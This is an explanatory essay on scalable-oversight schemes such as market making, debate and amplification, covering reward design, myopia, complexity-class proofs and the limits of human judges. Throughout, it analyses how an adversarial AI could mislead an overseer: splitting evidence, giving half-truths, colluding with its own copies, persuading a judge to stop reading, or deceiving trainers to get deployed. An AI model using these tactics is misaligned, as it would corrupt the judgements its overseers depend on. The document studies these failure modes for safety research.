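A price can reflect only what traders choose to reveal. If the best-informed trader earns more by withholding information or revealing it gradually, the price will be wrong or slow to become accurate, however well the market combines bets. Whether withholding pays depends on how the operator calculates the reward. An old proposal for hiring untrustworthy human experts is a simple example of the problem.

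### Paying for each change of mind

In *How to buy a truth from a liar*, Katja Grace imagines a woman who wants the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether to follow a certain plan. The woman knows an expert who has plenty of evidence, but she doesn't trust him. She can check that any evidence he shows her is genuine, but he chooses what to show, so he could probably make a case for either answer. She can't pay him extra for the truth because she doesn't know what it is.

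Grace solves this by paying him a fixed sum every time she changes her mind within an agreed period. Suppose his evidence as a whole favours the plan, but she still opposes it when the period is about to end. He could then show her everything he has left and collect one more payment. His most profitable strategy must therefore leave her with the correct conclusion, though perhaps without all the evidence.

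The trader may still mislead her before she reaches the right opinion. If she holds that opinion from the start, he earns nothing by confirming it, but he earns two payments if he first shows her the evidence against it and then the rest of the evidence.

The client could cheat too, by listening to everything and never admitting that she has changed her mind. Grace suggests that she commit in advance to act on her official opinion when the period ends, or to bet on it, so that she would lose something by misstating it. The scheme requires only that the full evidence has some chance of changing her mind, so she doesn't have to be perfectly rational. It also seems to work for questions about what she ought to do, because the expert doesn't have to share or even understand her values.

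But the judge has to keep listening. In the comments under *AI safety via market making*, a reader called Ofer described an argument that convinces the judge of something false and persuades her to read nothing further. Her opinion would then be stable, but she would never see the evidence that could correct it.

### Evidence in small pieces

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, wrote about Grace's scheme and eventually concluded that it was untenable. According to *AI safety via market making*, he objected that an expert who plans ahead will split his information into ever smaller pieces to make the most money.

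Suppose the client pays in proportion to how far her belief moves, and all the evidence together would take her from 0.5 to 0.9. If the expert shows her everything at once, he earns 0.4. If he first shows her evidence that takes her to 0.7, then evidence that brings her back to 0.5, and then the rest, he earns 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.8. She ends up with the same belief but pays twice as much. The extra money comes entirely from the reversal, since going from 0.5 to 0.7 and then straight to 0.9 would still earn only 0.4.

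A more careful client would allow for the expert's tricks, so that she could never predict which way he would move her next, but she would still overpay. Suppose the full evidence will take her probability from 0.5 to either 0 or 1. If she receives it all at once, she pays 0.5. If the expert can cut it into pieces that each move her by 0.1, with up and down equally likely, she will on average need 25 pieces to reach certainty and pay 2.5. With pieces that move her by 0.01, the averages rise to 2,500 pieces and a payment of 25. Her average bill grows without limit as the pieces shrink, so the expert wants them as small as possible.

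Paying the square of each change instead would protect this client. The full evidence would then cost her 0.25 if it came all at once, and an average of 0.25 if it came in 25 or 2,500 pieces. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Hubinger uses as the adversary's reward for open-ended questions, has the same property, and the total averages 0.69 however many pieces the expert splits the evidence into.

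Neither formula helps a client whose beliefs the expert can predictably steer. The Kullback–Leibler formula pays 0.54 for moving the client to 0.7 and back before going to 0.9, compared with 0.37 for going directly to 0.9. Any formula that pays for movement as it happens, and never takes the money back, will reward such a detour.

### Myopia per step and per episode

Hubinger accepts this criticism and asks for an adversary that doesn't plan ahead. In his design, a step is one argument and an episode is one whole run on a question. An adversary with per-step myopia chooses whichever argument earns the most now. One with only per-episode myopia maximizes its total earnings for the current run but ignores later runs. In the example above, the per-step adversary goes directly to 0.9, because that earns 0.4 immediately instead of 0.2, while the per-episode adversary takes the detour.

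He calls the need for myopia "more of a feature than a bug", partly because he thinks nearly every way of training advanced AI needs some form of it. A model that cares about reward in later episodes may deceive its trainers in the current one to get deployed. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore probably needs at least per-episode myopia, which he thinks is very hard to enforce. He expects per-step myopia to be easier to check, because an inspector only has to detect whether the model plans ahead, not how far.

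Per-step myopia would stop the adversary from revealing evidence slowly, but not from being one-sided. Hubinger expects a myopic adversary to reveal at once everything that pushes the prediction in its chosen direction. Suppose the favourable evidence alone would move the prediction from 0.5 to 0.95, the unfavourable evidence alone would move it to 0.2, and both together would move it to 0.6. The adversary earns 0.45 by showing only the favourable evidence and 0.1 by showing everything. In the next step, it earns another 0.35 by showing the unfavourable evidence, which brings the prediction down to 0.6. The judge therefore hears everything, but only after a misleading first step. The design depends on the predictor learning to expect the second step when it sees the first.

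### The coin-flip counterexample

The adversary may also be able to stop the predictor from ever learning the truth, a problem Rohin Shah raised in the comments under Hubinger's proposal. In the equilibrium Hubinger hopes for, the predictor gives the right answer immediately and no argument changes its answer, so the adversary earns nothing and would earn more by keeping the predictor uncertain.

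In Shah's example, the question is how many of a large number of coin flips came up heads. Both models can see all the coins, but the judge can look at only one at a time. Her answer is the number of heads she has seen, plus half the number of coins she hasn't seen.

Suppose there are 1,000 coins, 600 of them heads, and the run lasts ten rounds. If the adversary shows the judge one random coin per round, her final answer will be about 501, the sum of six heads and half of the 990 unseen coins. The predictor's score depends on her opinion, so training moves its answer toward 501 instead of 600. Because the predictor can't predict which coins the adversary will pick, each head raises its answer by about 0.4 and each tail lowers it by about 0.6. The adversary therefore earns roughly half a point per round for as long as training continues.

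The limit of ten rounds partly causes the problem, since the judge could never see 1,000 coins in that time. But Shah suspected that the problem would remain without the limit, because the adversary could sometimes choose to show nothing.

With one coin and one round, the adversary earns more by showing the coin half the time than by always showing it. The coin has landed heads, and the judge gives heads a probability of 1 if she sees the coin and 0.5 if she doesn't. If the adversary always shows it, the predictor learns to answer 1, and the adversary earns nothing. If the adversary shows it half the time, the judge's final probability averages 0.75, so that is the predictor's best answer. The adversary then earns 0.25 whether it shows the coin or not.

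Hubinger replies that such an adversary is not myopic in the sense he means, because it gains from hiding the coin only if its habit of hiding coins has already affected what the predictor learned. He wants an adversary that treats the predictor as fixed and chooses the argument that earns the most against it. He compares this with causal decision theory, in which an agent considers only what its action will cause. Shah's adversary is closer to evidential decision theory, in which an agent also considers what its choice is evidence for. Hubinger adds that an evidential agent could be deceptive even if its goals were short-term, so he would want to exclude it from any design.

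This reply doesn't solve the problem in the one-coin game. Suppose the predictor has learned to answer 1. An adversary that takes this as given will hide the coin, because showing it earns nothing, while hiding it keeps the judge at 0.5 and earns 0.5. The predictor then learns to answer 0.5, and now the adversary earns 0.5 by showing the coin. The two models can settle only if the adversary shows the coin at random half the time and the predictor answers 0.75. In a separate comment, Shah had suggested that the only stable outcome might be a mixture of strategies that gives the true answer only some of the time. Longer runs might solve the problem, as long as a run can't end while the coin is still hidden.

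Shah also asked how to train the kind of adversary Hubinger wants. Hubinger proposed starting with a method that rewards each step separately, such as a policy gradient algorithm, which makes an action more likely the more reward it earned. He conceded that this only avoids pushing the model towards the wrong kind of reasoning. To be sure of the right kind, the trainers would also have to inspect the model's internals, and he said it was unknown whether that would work.

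Shah thought the proposal fails at this point. He guessed that, even with unlimited data and an unlimited model, the training would not produce a predictor that tells the truth about the coins. He was more confident about debate. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and he thought one could prove that a model training against itself in such a game reaches the equilibrium. He said he might write some simple code to test the coin example. In the one-coin game, the test would be whether predictions average about 0.75 when the right answer is 1.

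### When traders in real markets wait

Exchanges such as Kalshi pay only when the event has happened, so traders can't profit by moving the price indirectly. Intermediate prices cancel out under Hanson's rule, so a trader who moves the price to 0.70 and then back up to 0.90 earns the same as one who moves it straight to 0.90. A trader alone in such a market gains nothing by delaying what they reveal.

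When other traders are present, timing matters again, because each trader is paid for improving on the price she finds. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, prove that a trader's expected reward under the logarithmic rule equals the conditional mutual information between what she reveals and the outcome, given everything that traders have already revealed. This is the amount by which her information reduces the remaining uncertainty about the outcome. She therefore has to work out whether her information will be worth more before or after the others trade.

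*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) illustrates both possibilities with a commuter who wonders whether it will rain. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes, since each is probably worth less to her once she has the other. Temperature and dew point are complements, since neither indicates much alone, but rain is likely when the two are close.

Suppose Ann and Bob trade with Hanson's market maker at b = 100. In the first case, a claim starts at 50 cents, and each trader has a report on it that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. In the second, the claim is that a company will reach its profit target, which it will do only if sales are good in two countries. Good and bad sales are equally likely in each country, Ann knows about one country and Bob about the other, and the price starts at 25 cents. The table gives Ann's expected profit if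 both trade honestly.

| Case | Ann trades before Bob | Ann trades after Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent reports (substitutes) | $19.27 | $12.65 |
| Two countries' sales (complements) | $21.58 | $34.66 |

Suppose Ann has one turn before Bob and another after him. In the first case, she should reveal her report on her first turn. In the second, she should leave the price unchanged until he has traded. If both have many turns, both have reason to wait.

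Kong and Schoenebeck credit the original result to 2010 work by Chen and others, which covered signals that are independent once the outcome is known (substitutes) and signals that are independent to begin with (complements). Chen and Waggoner extend the result to a broader definition, in which signals are substitutes if each becomes less valuable as others come in, and complements if each becomes more valuable. They find that in every equilibrium, traders rush to reveal signals that are substitutes in a strong enough sense, and delay as long as possible when the signals are complements in the same sense.

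The converses also hold. If signals are not strong substitutes, then for some order of arrival there is no equilibrium in which every trader reveals immediately. The definition has to be strong because a trader can reveal only part of what she knows, or a less precise version of it. Kong and Schoenebeck mention an earlier result in which a trader with a single bit of information would like to release part of it immediately and part of it last.

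Traders who hide nothing can also fail to combine their information when their signals are complements. In another of Kong and Schoenebeck's examples, Alice and Bob each flip a fair coin in private, and the question is whether the two coins landed differently. Each honestly announces a probability of 50%. Because they agree, neither has a reason to say more, although together they know the answer. They couldn't get any further in a market, where traders can communicate only by changing the number of shares sold, as *Multistable Perception, False Consensus, and Information Complements* (2023) describes it. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that such a false consensus cannot occur if the signals are independent given the outcome, so agreement in that case means that the price already reflects everything the traders know.

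In the Hard version of Galanis's markets, the AI traders' facts about the three countries were complements, so a strategic trader with several turns should have waited for the others to trade first. Extra rounds made little difference, so the models may have traded on what they knew without waiting. More strategic traders might do worse as a group.

A better payment formula may not avoid the problem. Chen and Waggoner found that, broadly speaking, it isn't always possible to design a scoring rule that makes a given set of signals substitutes, and that no useful signals are substitutes for every decision.

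One remedy, which human markets lack, is to replace Hubinger's single adversary with several copies of the same model. Once one copy has revealed a fact, the others can earn nothing by revealing it again, so a copy that waits risks losing its reward.

### A half-truth that sells

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh study disclosure in markets where people buy information. An old problem in such markets is that a buyer can't tell what a piece of information is worth until she has seen it, and by then she no longer needs to buy it. In an earlier design, the Information Bazaar, a language model inspects the information for the buyer and decides whether she should pay.

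Inspection doesn't solve the problem if the seller is holding back other relevant information. In the following example, the numbers come from Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, and the story is added for illustration. A buyer wants to know the probability that a company will default on its debts, and starts with an estimate of 0.1. The seller knows that the finance director has just resigned, which would raise the buyer's estimate to 0.4. He also knows that she had announced her retirement a year earlier, which would bring the estimate back down to 0.2.

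Suppose the buyer pays for the improvement in her expected logarithmic score, as she sees it immediately after reading. The resignation alone is then worth

0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) ≈ 0.31,

while the resignation and the context together are worth only about 0.04. (The paper compares ln 0.4 − ln 0.1 with ln 0.2 − ln 0.1, which are the gains if the company does default. The half-truth pays better either way.) The seller therefore keeps the context to himself, and the buyer is left with an estimate twice as high as it should be.

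A suspicious buyer could infer from the seller's silence what he is withholding. In the paper's example, the context that goes with the first fact raises the estimate to 0.5 in two cases out of three and lowers it to 0.2 in the third. A seller whose context raised the estimate would have revealed it, because that would have earned him more. If he stays silent, the buyer should therefore infer that his context lowers the estimate, and move to 0.2 herself. But this works only if she knows that the seller has the context, and in practice she often won't know what an expert or an AI model could tell her.

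For ordinary information markets, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a recursive inspection protocol. Before the buyer's model decides what to buy, it can request information from the market about the offers, then about the offers that request brings in, and so on to a fixed depth. In the default example, another seller could offer the model the context while it was considering the news of the resignation.

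The model must remember what it learns at each level. Suppose a buyer can eat raw beans, boiled beans or rice. The first sellers offer the information that beans are toxic and that rice is unhealthy, and a second-level seller offers the information that boiling removes the toxins. If the buyer uses the fact about boiling only to choose among the first offers, and then forgets it, the best she can do is eat the rice, whereas if she remembers it, she boils the beans. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that a buyer who doesn't yet know what the market will offer can expect to do at least as well with their protocol as with any other in which she can use only the information she has bought. They have also built a working server for such a market, and suggest using it for product inspections and fact-checking.

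### Scoring every contribution at the end

Training an AI model is a different case, because the model has to generate its information at some cost, but the trainers can run as many copies of it as they like. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose the marginal value mechanism for this case. The first copy makes a contribution, the second may add to it, and so on until the next copy expects to earn less by contributing than by staying silent. After each contribution, the judge records what she would decide at that point. After the last one, she uses everything she has learned to estimate how much each contribution improved her decision. Each copy's reward is that improvement minus the cost of its contribution.

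The table applies this to the default example, with no costs.

| Contribution | Change in forecast | Reward on the spot | Reward at the end, with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First copy gives only the resignation | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.311 | −0.047 |
| Second copy adds the context | 0.4 to 0.2 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| First copy gives both | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.044 | 0.044 |

The judge's final probability is 0.2, so she calculates the half-truth's reward as 0.2 ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.6/0.9), which is negative. The first copy can expect the second to add the missing context, because the second earns 0.092 by doing so. The first copy therefore does better by revealing everything at once, which earns it 0.044.

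For forecasts, this is Hanson's rule with the judge's final belief in place of the event. Hubinger's adversary would have lost money under it on the titanium argument about the painting. As in Hanson's market, a copy loses by moving a forecast away from its final value. A copy that pulled a forecast from 0.7 back to 0.5, in a run that later ended at 0.9, would lose about 0.25.

The rewards for the two separate contributions add up to the reward for giving both at once. This leaves room for collusion, because the total depends on the judge's final estimate. If every copy withheld the context, the judge would finish at 0.4 and the first copy would earn 0.311, more than all the copies together can earn by revealing everything. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore insist that the trainers must not fix the number of copies in advance, so that another copy can always enter and earn 0.092 by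 revealing the context. They argue that this should prevent collusion but don't prove it, and copies of one model may be unusually good at predicting that the next copy will also withhold the context.

Their theorem describes the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each copy does what is best for it given how later copies would respond, whatever has been contributed so far. It depends on the idea of an inextensible contribution, meaning one that no later copy can profitably add to once it takes further replies into account. A profitable-looking addition may exist, but there is always a profitable answer to it that leaves the record inextensible again. In equilibrium:

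- the first copy makes an inextensible contribution;
- every later copy stays silent;
- among all inextensible contributions, the first copy picks the one that looks most valuable to the judge on its own.

If contributions cost nothing, a version of Grace's argument applies. Suppose the judge's forecast differed from the one that all the evidence supports. A later copy could then present all the missing evidence and earn a reward for improving the forecast, and no one would have any evidence left to answer it. The first contribution must therefore lead to the fully informed forecast. Unlike Grace's expert, the first copy has no reason to mislead the judge along the way, since it would lose reward for the error at the end.

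### When the truth costs too much to defend

The argument fails if some of the evidence is expensive, as Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show with a counterexample. A judge has to choose between options 0 and 1, and she gets 1 for the right choice and nothing for the wrong one. Option 0 looks better at first. One piece of information favours option 1, a second refutes the first, and a third refutes the second, so option 1 is better once everything is known. The first two pieces are cheap, but the third costs 100.

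If the first copy presents the first piece, the second copy can earn about 1 by refuting it. A third copy could correct the judge, but it would have to spend 100 to earn 1, so it stays silent. The judge ends up favouring option 0 and concludes that the first contribution made her decision worse, which gives the first copy a reward of about −1. The first copy foresees this and says nothing. The judge then chooses the wrong option, even though a single true statement that took little to produce would have led her to the right one.

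Such cases may be common wherever a doubt is much easier to raise than to resolve. Anyone can point out that a drug trial might have enrolled unusually healthy patients, but it may take a second trial to show that this made no difference. The adversary in Hubinger's formulas can produce an argument without using any resources, so the problem doesn't appear there, but a real model needs computing time to find a good argument and a judge needs time to read it.

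Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the judge's loss can never exceed some measure of the cost of defending the right answer. In their example the loss is 1 and the defence costs 100, so such a bound would allow losses much larger than the actual one. They suggest using the bound to compare oversight schemes, which would favour schemes that keep the cost of defending a true answer low.

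## Can the price be right where the judge cannot check?

Market making scores the predictor against the judge's final opinion instead of an outside event, so the predictor gains nothing by being right when she is wrong. Its answers can still be better than her unaided ones, because she gives her opinion only after reading the adversary's arguments, and people can follow many arguments they could never have found themselves. In 2020, people disagreed about how far the price can go beyond the judge's own ability, largely in the comments under *AI safety via market making*.

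### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah objected that market making needs a judge who can work out the answer from the arguments she sees, whereas debate only needs one who can tell which of two arguments is better. He matched market making with the complexity class NP and debate with PSPACE, which contains all of NP and probably a great deal more. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every yes answer has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is in PSPACE if a program can solve it with an amount of memory limited in the same way, however long that takes.

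His example was a judge who can add only two numbers at a time and wants the sum of a long list. Suppose the list has 1,024 numbers. In a debate, one model gives the total and the sum of each half, and the judge checks that the two sums add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of those sums is wrong too, and the other model identifies a wrong one. The first model then splits that half in the same way. After ten splits, the dispute is about a single number, which the judge can look up.

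Shah thought this shortcut was unavailable in market making. The judge can't check the adversary's claim about half the list, so she has no reason to believe it, and the arguments would have to cover all 1,023 additions.

### Letting arguments cite the price

Hubinger replied that the shortcut does work if the adversary's arguments may cite the predictor's own answers to other questions. The judge has to follow a strict rule and ignore everything except two kinds of argument:

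1. The sum of a list with one number in it is that number.
2. The sum of a longer list is z, because the predictor's most likely answer for the first half is x, its most likely answer for the second half is y, and x + y = z.

For the list 3, 8, 4, 6, the table shows the only argument the judge will accept on each question once the predictor has settled on the answers in the rows above.

| List | Only acceptable argument | Stable answer |
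|---|---|---|
| each number alone | it is the only number in the list | 3, 8, 4 or 6 |
| 3, 8 | the predictor answers 3 and 8, and 3 + 8 = 11 | 11 |
| 4, 6 | the predictor answers 4 and 6, and 4 + 6 = 10 | 10 |
| 3, 8, 4, 6 | the predictor answers 11 and 10, and 11 + 10 = 21 | 21 |

If the predictor answered 19 to the last question, the adversary could earn a reward by presenting the argument for 21. The judge would accept it, and training would move the predictor towards 21. Once the predictor answers 21, no argument the judge is willing to hear can change its answer.

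The proof for longer lists is by induction. The predictor must be right about single numbers. If it is also right about every list shorter than n, the only acceptable argument about a list of n numbers leads to the correct sum. After training, the predictor should therefore give the sum of all 1,024 numbers immediately, although the judge has never added more than two. In this idealised case, the price gives the correct sum, which the judge could not have checked alone.

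### From sums to any program that halts

Hubinger extended the argument far beyond arithmetic in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020). He assumed that:

- the judge can solve any problem in P, the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, but nothing harder;
- the models have unlimited computing power, and training finds the best possible ones;
- the judge can consult the models during training.

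A scheme reaches a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, the judge has some strategy under which any optimal model always answers correctly. She could then trust an optimal model's answer even though she couldn't verify it. Hubinger points out that debate also depends on optimal play, and that without it debate covers only NP, the class to which Shah had assigned market making.

The proof replaces the list of numbers with a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a long tape of symbols, a head that reads one symbol at a time, and an internal state. At each step, the machine looks up its state and the current symbol in a fixed table, which gives the symbol to write, the direction to move the head and the next state. The machine stops when it reaches a state marked "accept" or "reject", which is its answer.

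Suppose the question is what answer the machine will give if it continues from its current situation. The judge again considers only two kinds of argument. If the next step ends the calculation, she can check that step and read off the answer. Otherwise, the adversary describes the situation after one more step and cites the predictor's answer to the same question from there. She checks that the step follows the table and accepts the cited answer. The predictor must be right when one step remains, so it must also be right when two remain, and so on back to the start.

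A tape can be far too long for the judge to read, and there are two ways round this.

*With pointers*, the models' text can refer to other text of any length, as a link refers to a web page. The judge follows the pointers only to the symbols next to the Turing machine's head, so each check stays short. Market making then reaches R, the class of problems that can be decided by a program that always halts. The program must halt because otherwise the chain of pointers would never reach a last step.

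*Without pointers*, the adversary breaks the calculation into questions about single cells, such as which symbol is in a given cell after a given step. Each answer depends on only a few answers about the step before. No computer will ever complete a calculation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, but each step's number has at most 31 digits, so the judge can read a question about it. This version covers EXP, the problems that a program can solve in at most 2ᵖ steps, where p is some polynomial in the problem's size.

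Market making shares this advantage with amplification, which trains a model to imitate a person who can consult that same model. Hubinger had at first placed amplification at PSPACE, along with other schemes such as recursive reward modelling, in which people use AI help to evaluate the AI they are training. A reader then sketched a proof that amplification also reaches EXP, by asking about single cells in the same way. Hubinger had been preparing a similar proof, and he published it six days after the original post. The revised list follows.

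| Class | Schemes shown to reach it |
|---|---|
| P | imitating a person |
| PSPACE | debate |
| EXP | market making, amplification, recursive reward modelling |
| NEXP (a yes answer has a proof that may be exponentially long) | debate in which each side can cross-examine the other |
| R | market making with pointers, amplification with pointers |

Each class contains the ones above it. The results show only the minimum power of each scheme, so a scheme may be more powerful than its place suggests. The extra power seems to come from letting the judge rely on the model's answers to smaller questions. Amplification also does this, with no traders or prices.

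### When no question is smaller

Shah accepted the summation proof but doubted that it would carry over to ordinary questions. The judge has to trust answers that she can't verify, and during training many of those answers will be wrong. In the proof, every argument leads to clearly smaller questions, until the judge reaches one she can settle herself. Without that structure, wrong answers can support one another.

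In Shah's example, the predictor answers 2 when asked for 8 − 5 and 8 when asked for 2 + 5. The adversary defends each answer by citing the other, since 8 − 5 would be 2 if 2 + 5 were 8, and vice versa. He asks the reader to imagine much longer sums, where the judge can check that one equation follows from the other but can't check either result. Each wrong answer then agrees with the judge's final opinion, so training doesn't correct it.

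Hubinger answered that, for any question a program could settle, the judge can in principle insist on arguments that always lead to smaller questions. Shah thought people would not manage this in practice, and compared it to the claim that people could in principle write a perfect reward for an AI system. Another reader suggested that the judge would usually find a direct calculation more convincing than a circular argument. In the list above, suppose the predictor gives 31 for all four numbers and 21 for the first two. A judge who accepts subtraction could accept that the first two make 21 because 31 − 10 = 21. But the adversary could also argue that they make 11 because 3 + 8 = 11, and if the judge prefers that argument, the circular one fails. Shah agreed that true answers usually have many arguments in their favour and that it might be very unlikely for all of them to fail in the same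 way, but he wanted experiments to test this.

Questions with no obvious smaller versions are a harder problem. One can split a list in half, but there is no natural way to split the question of whether a new law would be fair.

Amplification has the same weakness. In another of Shah's examples, a person who has to add 100 and 100 asks an assistant for 2 × 100, the assistant asks a third person for 100 + 100, and the third person answers 150. A longer chain of assistants would pass on the same wrong answer. Debate may be somewhat safer, because the judge sees a whole line of argument and the opponent can point out that it is circular. If the circle is too long to fit in the debate, Shah hoped for a stalemate instead of a win for the dishonest side. One commenter proposed deducting part of a debater's score each time they break a claim into smaller ones, so that a debater whose argument never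 reached a claim the judge could check would lose.

### When the predictor is right most of the time

The induction also works only if the predictor is right about every smaller question. A list of four numbers involves seven questions, counting the four single numbers, the two halves and the whole. If the predictor independently makes a new mistake on 1% of questions, it has a 93% chance of making none on all seven. A list of 1,024 numbers involves 2,047 questions, and even with an error rate of 0.1% the chance falls to 13%. No realistic error rate would be low enough for a calculation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

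A commenter on Hubinger's proposal pointed out that such mistakes also spoil the training signal. Suppose the predictor wrongly gives 12 as the sum of 3 and 8. The adversary can then argue that the whole list adds to 22, because 12 + 10 = 22, and the judge will accept it. If the predictor had correctly answered 21 for the whole list, training would penalise it. The commenter thought that a useful theorem would guarantee a reasonable training signal for some class of problems, without assuming that the smaller answers are already correct.

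Hubinger replied that his theorem describes training with unlimited data. He also suggested training the predictor on some of the smaller questions whenever an argument cites them. Combined with the reader's observation that a half-trained model is more likely to be right about simple cases, this suggests a plausible way for training to succeed. The predictor would learn the single numbers first, then the pairs, then longer lists, with each level becoming reliable before the next one depended on it. But it would have to become very reliable at every level, and nobody appears to have tested how many levels a real model could manage.

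### Equilibria that no machine could reach

A reader of *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* objected that no machine people can build will solve problems outside P, at least when the problems are large. According to the paper's results, a market-making predictor in equilibrium would solve such problems, so no real predictor can be in that equilibrium. If the safety argument only describes the equilibrium, it doesn't apply to any system people could train.

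Hubinger largely agreed. He didn't think the results counted against a scheme, but said people would also need guarantees that hold away from equilibrium. Shah defended the proofs as a check worth making under idealised conditions. He said he trusts a training algorithm more if someone has proved that it would find the best policy given unlimited data and computing power, although no real run has either. He also warned against treating P too literally as the set of problems people can solve. No person can multiply a trillion numbers, although that problem is in P, and people can solve small examples of problems thought to lie outside P.

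Later work on debate tries to avoid the objection by limiting the models' computing power. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) describes a version in which the honest debater needs at most a logarithmic factor more computation than solving the problem requires. The number of human judgements can stay constant however long the calculation is. Market making has no comparable result.

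### Which proofs apply to a human judge

Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, argues that results like these matter for AI safety only if they relativise. A result relativises if it still holds when everyone involved can consult an oracle, a black box that answers questions in a single step. The oracle stands for human judgement, since we can ask a person what she thinks but can't write her judgement out as a formula.

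Some famous theorems fail this test. IP = PSPACE states that a single untrusted prover can convince a fast checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. This doesn't make a second debater unnecessary when the problem depends on human judgment, because the proof rewrites logical statements as polynomials and the checker tests them at random values other than true and false. If part of the problem is whether a person finds a clause fair, the checker would need her opinion on meaningless questions, such as whether she approves when a true-or-false fact has the value 17. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) notes that the theorem still holds if the oracle comes with a suitable extension to such values, but a human judge can't provide one.

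The matching theorem for debate relativises, because it treats the problem only as a game in which two players take turns and the judge assesses the final position. Hubinger's step-by-step proof seems to relativise too. If a step of the calculation requires a human opinion, the judge can supply it herself if the question is short enough for her to read.

Irving still suspects that R is the wrong result for market making. He expects the class to shrink once the theory includes more practical obstacles, such as the limited human data available for training, though he says he has no formal model of this. The pointers are also unrealistic, because no computer has room for text of unlimited length. Shah doesn't expect any of these schemes to work by simulating a Turing machine. He finds the original proof for debate more convincing because it describes what debaters are supposed to do, which is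 narrow a disagreement to a point that the judge can settle.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) examines what a single prover can achieve when a human judge is part of the calculation. It cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method can work for every calculation of this kind. If the final answer depends on every one of 10,000 human judgements being right, the checker has to look at all of them.

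Chen and colleagues then prove that efficient checking is possible if the answer is robust, meaning that it stays the same if a small fraction of the judgements are wrong. Suppose an AI reports 10,000 judgements about passages in a contract, and the overall verdict would be the same even if 1% of them were wrong. If more than 100 of the reports are false, a person who checks 300 at random has at least a 95% chance of finding a false one. Otherwise, the verdict is right anyway. When later questions depend on earlier answers, the full method also requires the AI to send checksums of its answers at the start, so that it can't change them after learning which ones the person will check.

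This gives a better idea of where market making could be reliable than the complexity classes do. Hubinger's proofs follow calculations in which one wrong step can change the result. If a question has many separate pieces of evidence and the answer doesn't depend on any one of them, market making could still reach the right answer despite some mistakes by both the predictor and the judge. But the proofs by Chen and colleagues don't cover market making, and someone would still have to show that its training procedure can use this robustness.

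### Mistakes that every judge makes

Chen and colleagues suggest making a question robust by rephrasing it, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works if people make different mistakes. But *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), warns that human biases are strongly correlated between judges and over time. It calls systematic human error a major problem for debate, and asks whether a new method could stop a model from steering the judge towards questions that people tend to get wrong. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a separate plan for showing that an AI system is safe, lists good human input as one of the conditions debate needs.

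Market making has the same problem. If the predictor wrongly outputs 12 for 3 + 8, more training should correct it, because the judge knows the sum is 11. But if the judge always believes that 3 + 8 = 12, the predictor learns to answer 12, and then 22 for the whole list. Both answers are stable, and a more capable predictor would just reproduce her mistake more accurately.

The judge may find a false argument more persuasive than any true one. Hubinger was therefore unsure whether the answers would be good even if training worked perfectly and the predictor reported exactly what the judge would finally believe. In the discussion under *AI safety via market making*, he added that his preference for market making's equilibrium over debate's was not very strong.

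An argument that persuades the judge to stop reading, like the one Ofer described, has a similar effect. All later predictions equal her mistaken final opinion, so the predictor has the lowest possible loss, and the adversary has already received its reward. Another reader imagined a message that tells the judge to run out of the room. She might never need to receive it, because a predictor that expected her to leave could settle on the same answer without her. Ofer later added that debate seems to have such problems too.

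### When the price never settles

There may also be no stable price. Shah pointed out that this happens if, for every answer, the adversary can find something that would make the judge give a different one, even when the first answer was true. In the coin-flip example, an adversary might keep the predictor uncertain by choosing what to reveal, and misleading arguments could have the same effect.

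Suppose a list of 100 numbers adds up to about 1,000, and the predictor gives that total. The adversary claims that it picked two numbers at random and got 20 and 30, so the total should be about 2,500. In fact, it deliberately picked two of the largest numbers. If this claim moves the judge's opinion even slightly, the adversary has a reason to make it.

Hubinger replied that the predictor gains nothing from the trick once it can predict that a later argument will undo it. Cross-examination might expose the lie about the random choice, or the adversary could remind the judge to accept only the two strict forms of argument. Shah answered that the corrections must fit within the number of arguments the judge can read, which brings back his original objection.

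Hubinger suggested that the adversary could save space by asking the predictor whether the judge ought to be convinced by the misleading argument, then citing the answer. Shah agreed that a sufficiently capable system could solve any computable problem if the judge trusts such citations and training still works. By the end, they disagreed mainly about whether training would work when the judge relies on answers she can't check.

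### Questions that take centuries

Opinions on some questions settle too slowly to be used in any training run. One commenter asked Hubinger to imagine asking an educated person in 1690, "Is liberal democracy a good idea?" People have argued about it for more than three hundred years and still don't fully understand whether it is rational to vote, or what stops harmful ideas from spreading when speech is free. What would the predictor answer if asked a question as hard for us as that one was in 1690?

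If training runs stopped after a fixed number of rounds, the judge's opinion on a question like this would mostly reflect her background and temperament. This would do less harm if she kept her estimate close to 50% until she had heard enough, but the commenter doubted that most people could.

Hubinger would instead continue each run until the predictions settle, so the training data would include only questions that settle reasonably quickly. He couldn't say what the predictor would do with slower ones, because that depends on unknown facts about how neural networks generalise. He guessed that a much larger model trained with existing methods would try to deceive its users. If it didn't, he thought it would probably pursue some odd substitute for the judge's settled opinion. He expected it to continue past the lengths it had seen in training only if it actually tried to forecast her opinion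 after further discussion. He presented market making as a promising training target, but did not claim to have solved the problem of getting a model to pursue it on unfamiliar questions.

The commenter worried most about urgent decisions with permanent effects, such as whether to support a system of government run partly by AI, or how to respond to extortion by a hostile superintelligence. Hubinger said he would like people to avoid irreversible decisions while they are still working things out, but admitted this might not be possible. He also hoped more capable AI would help, if people could find a way to make it honestly report everything it knows.

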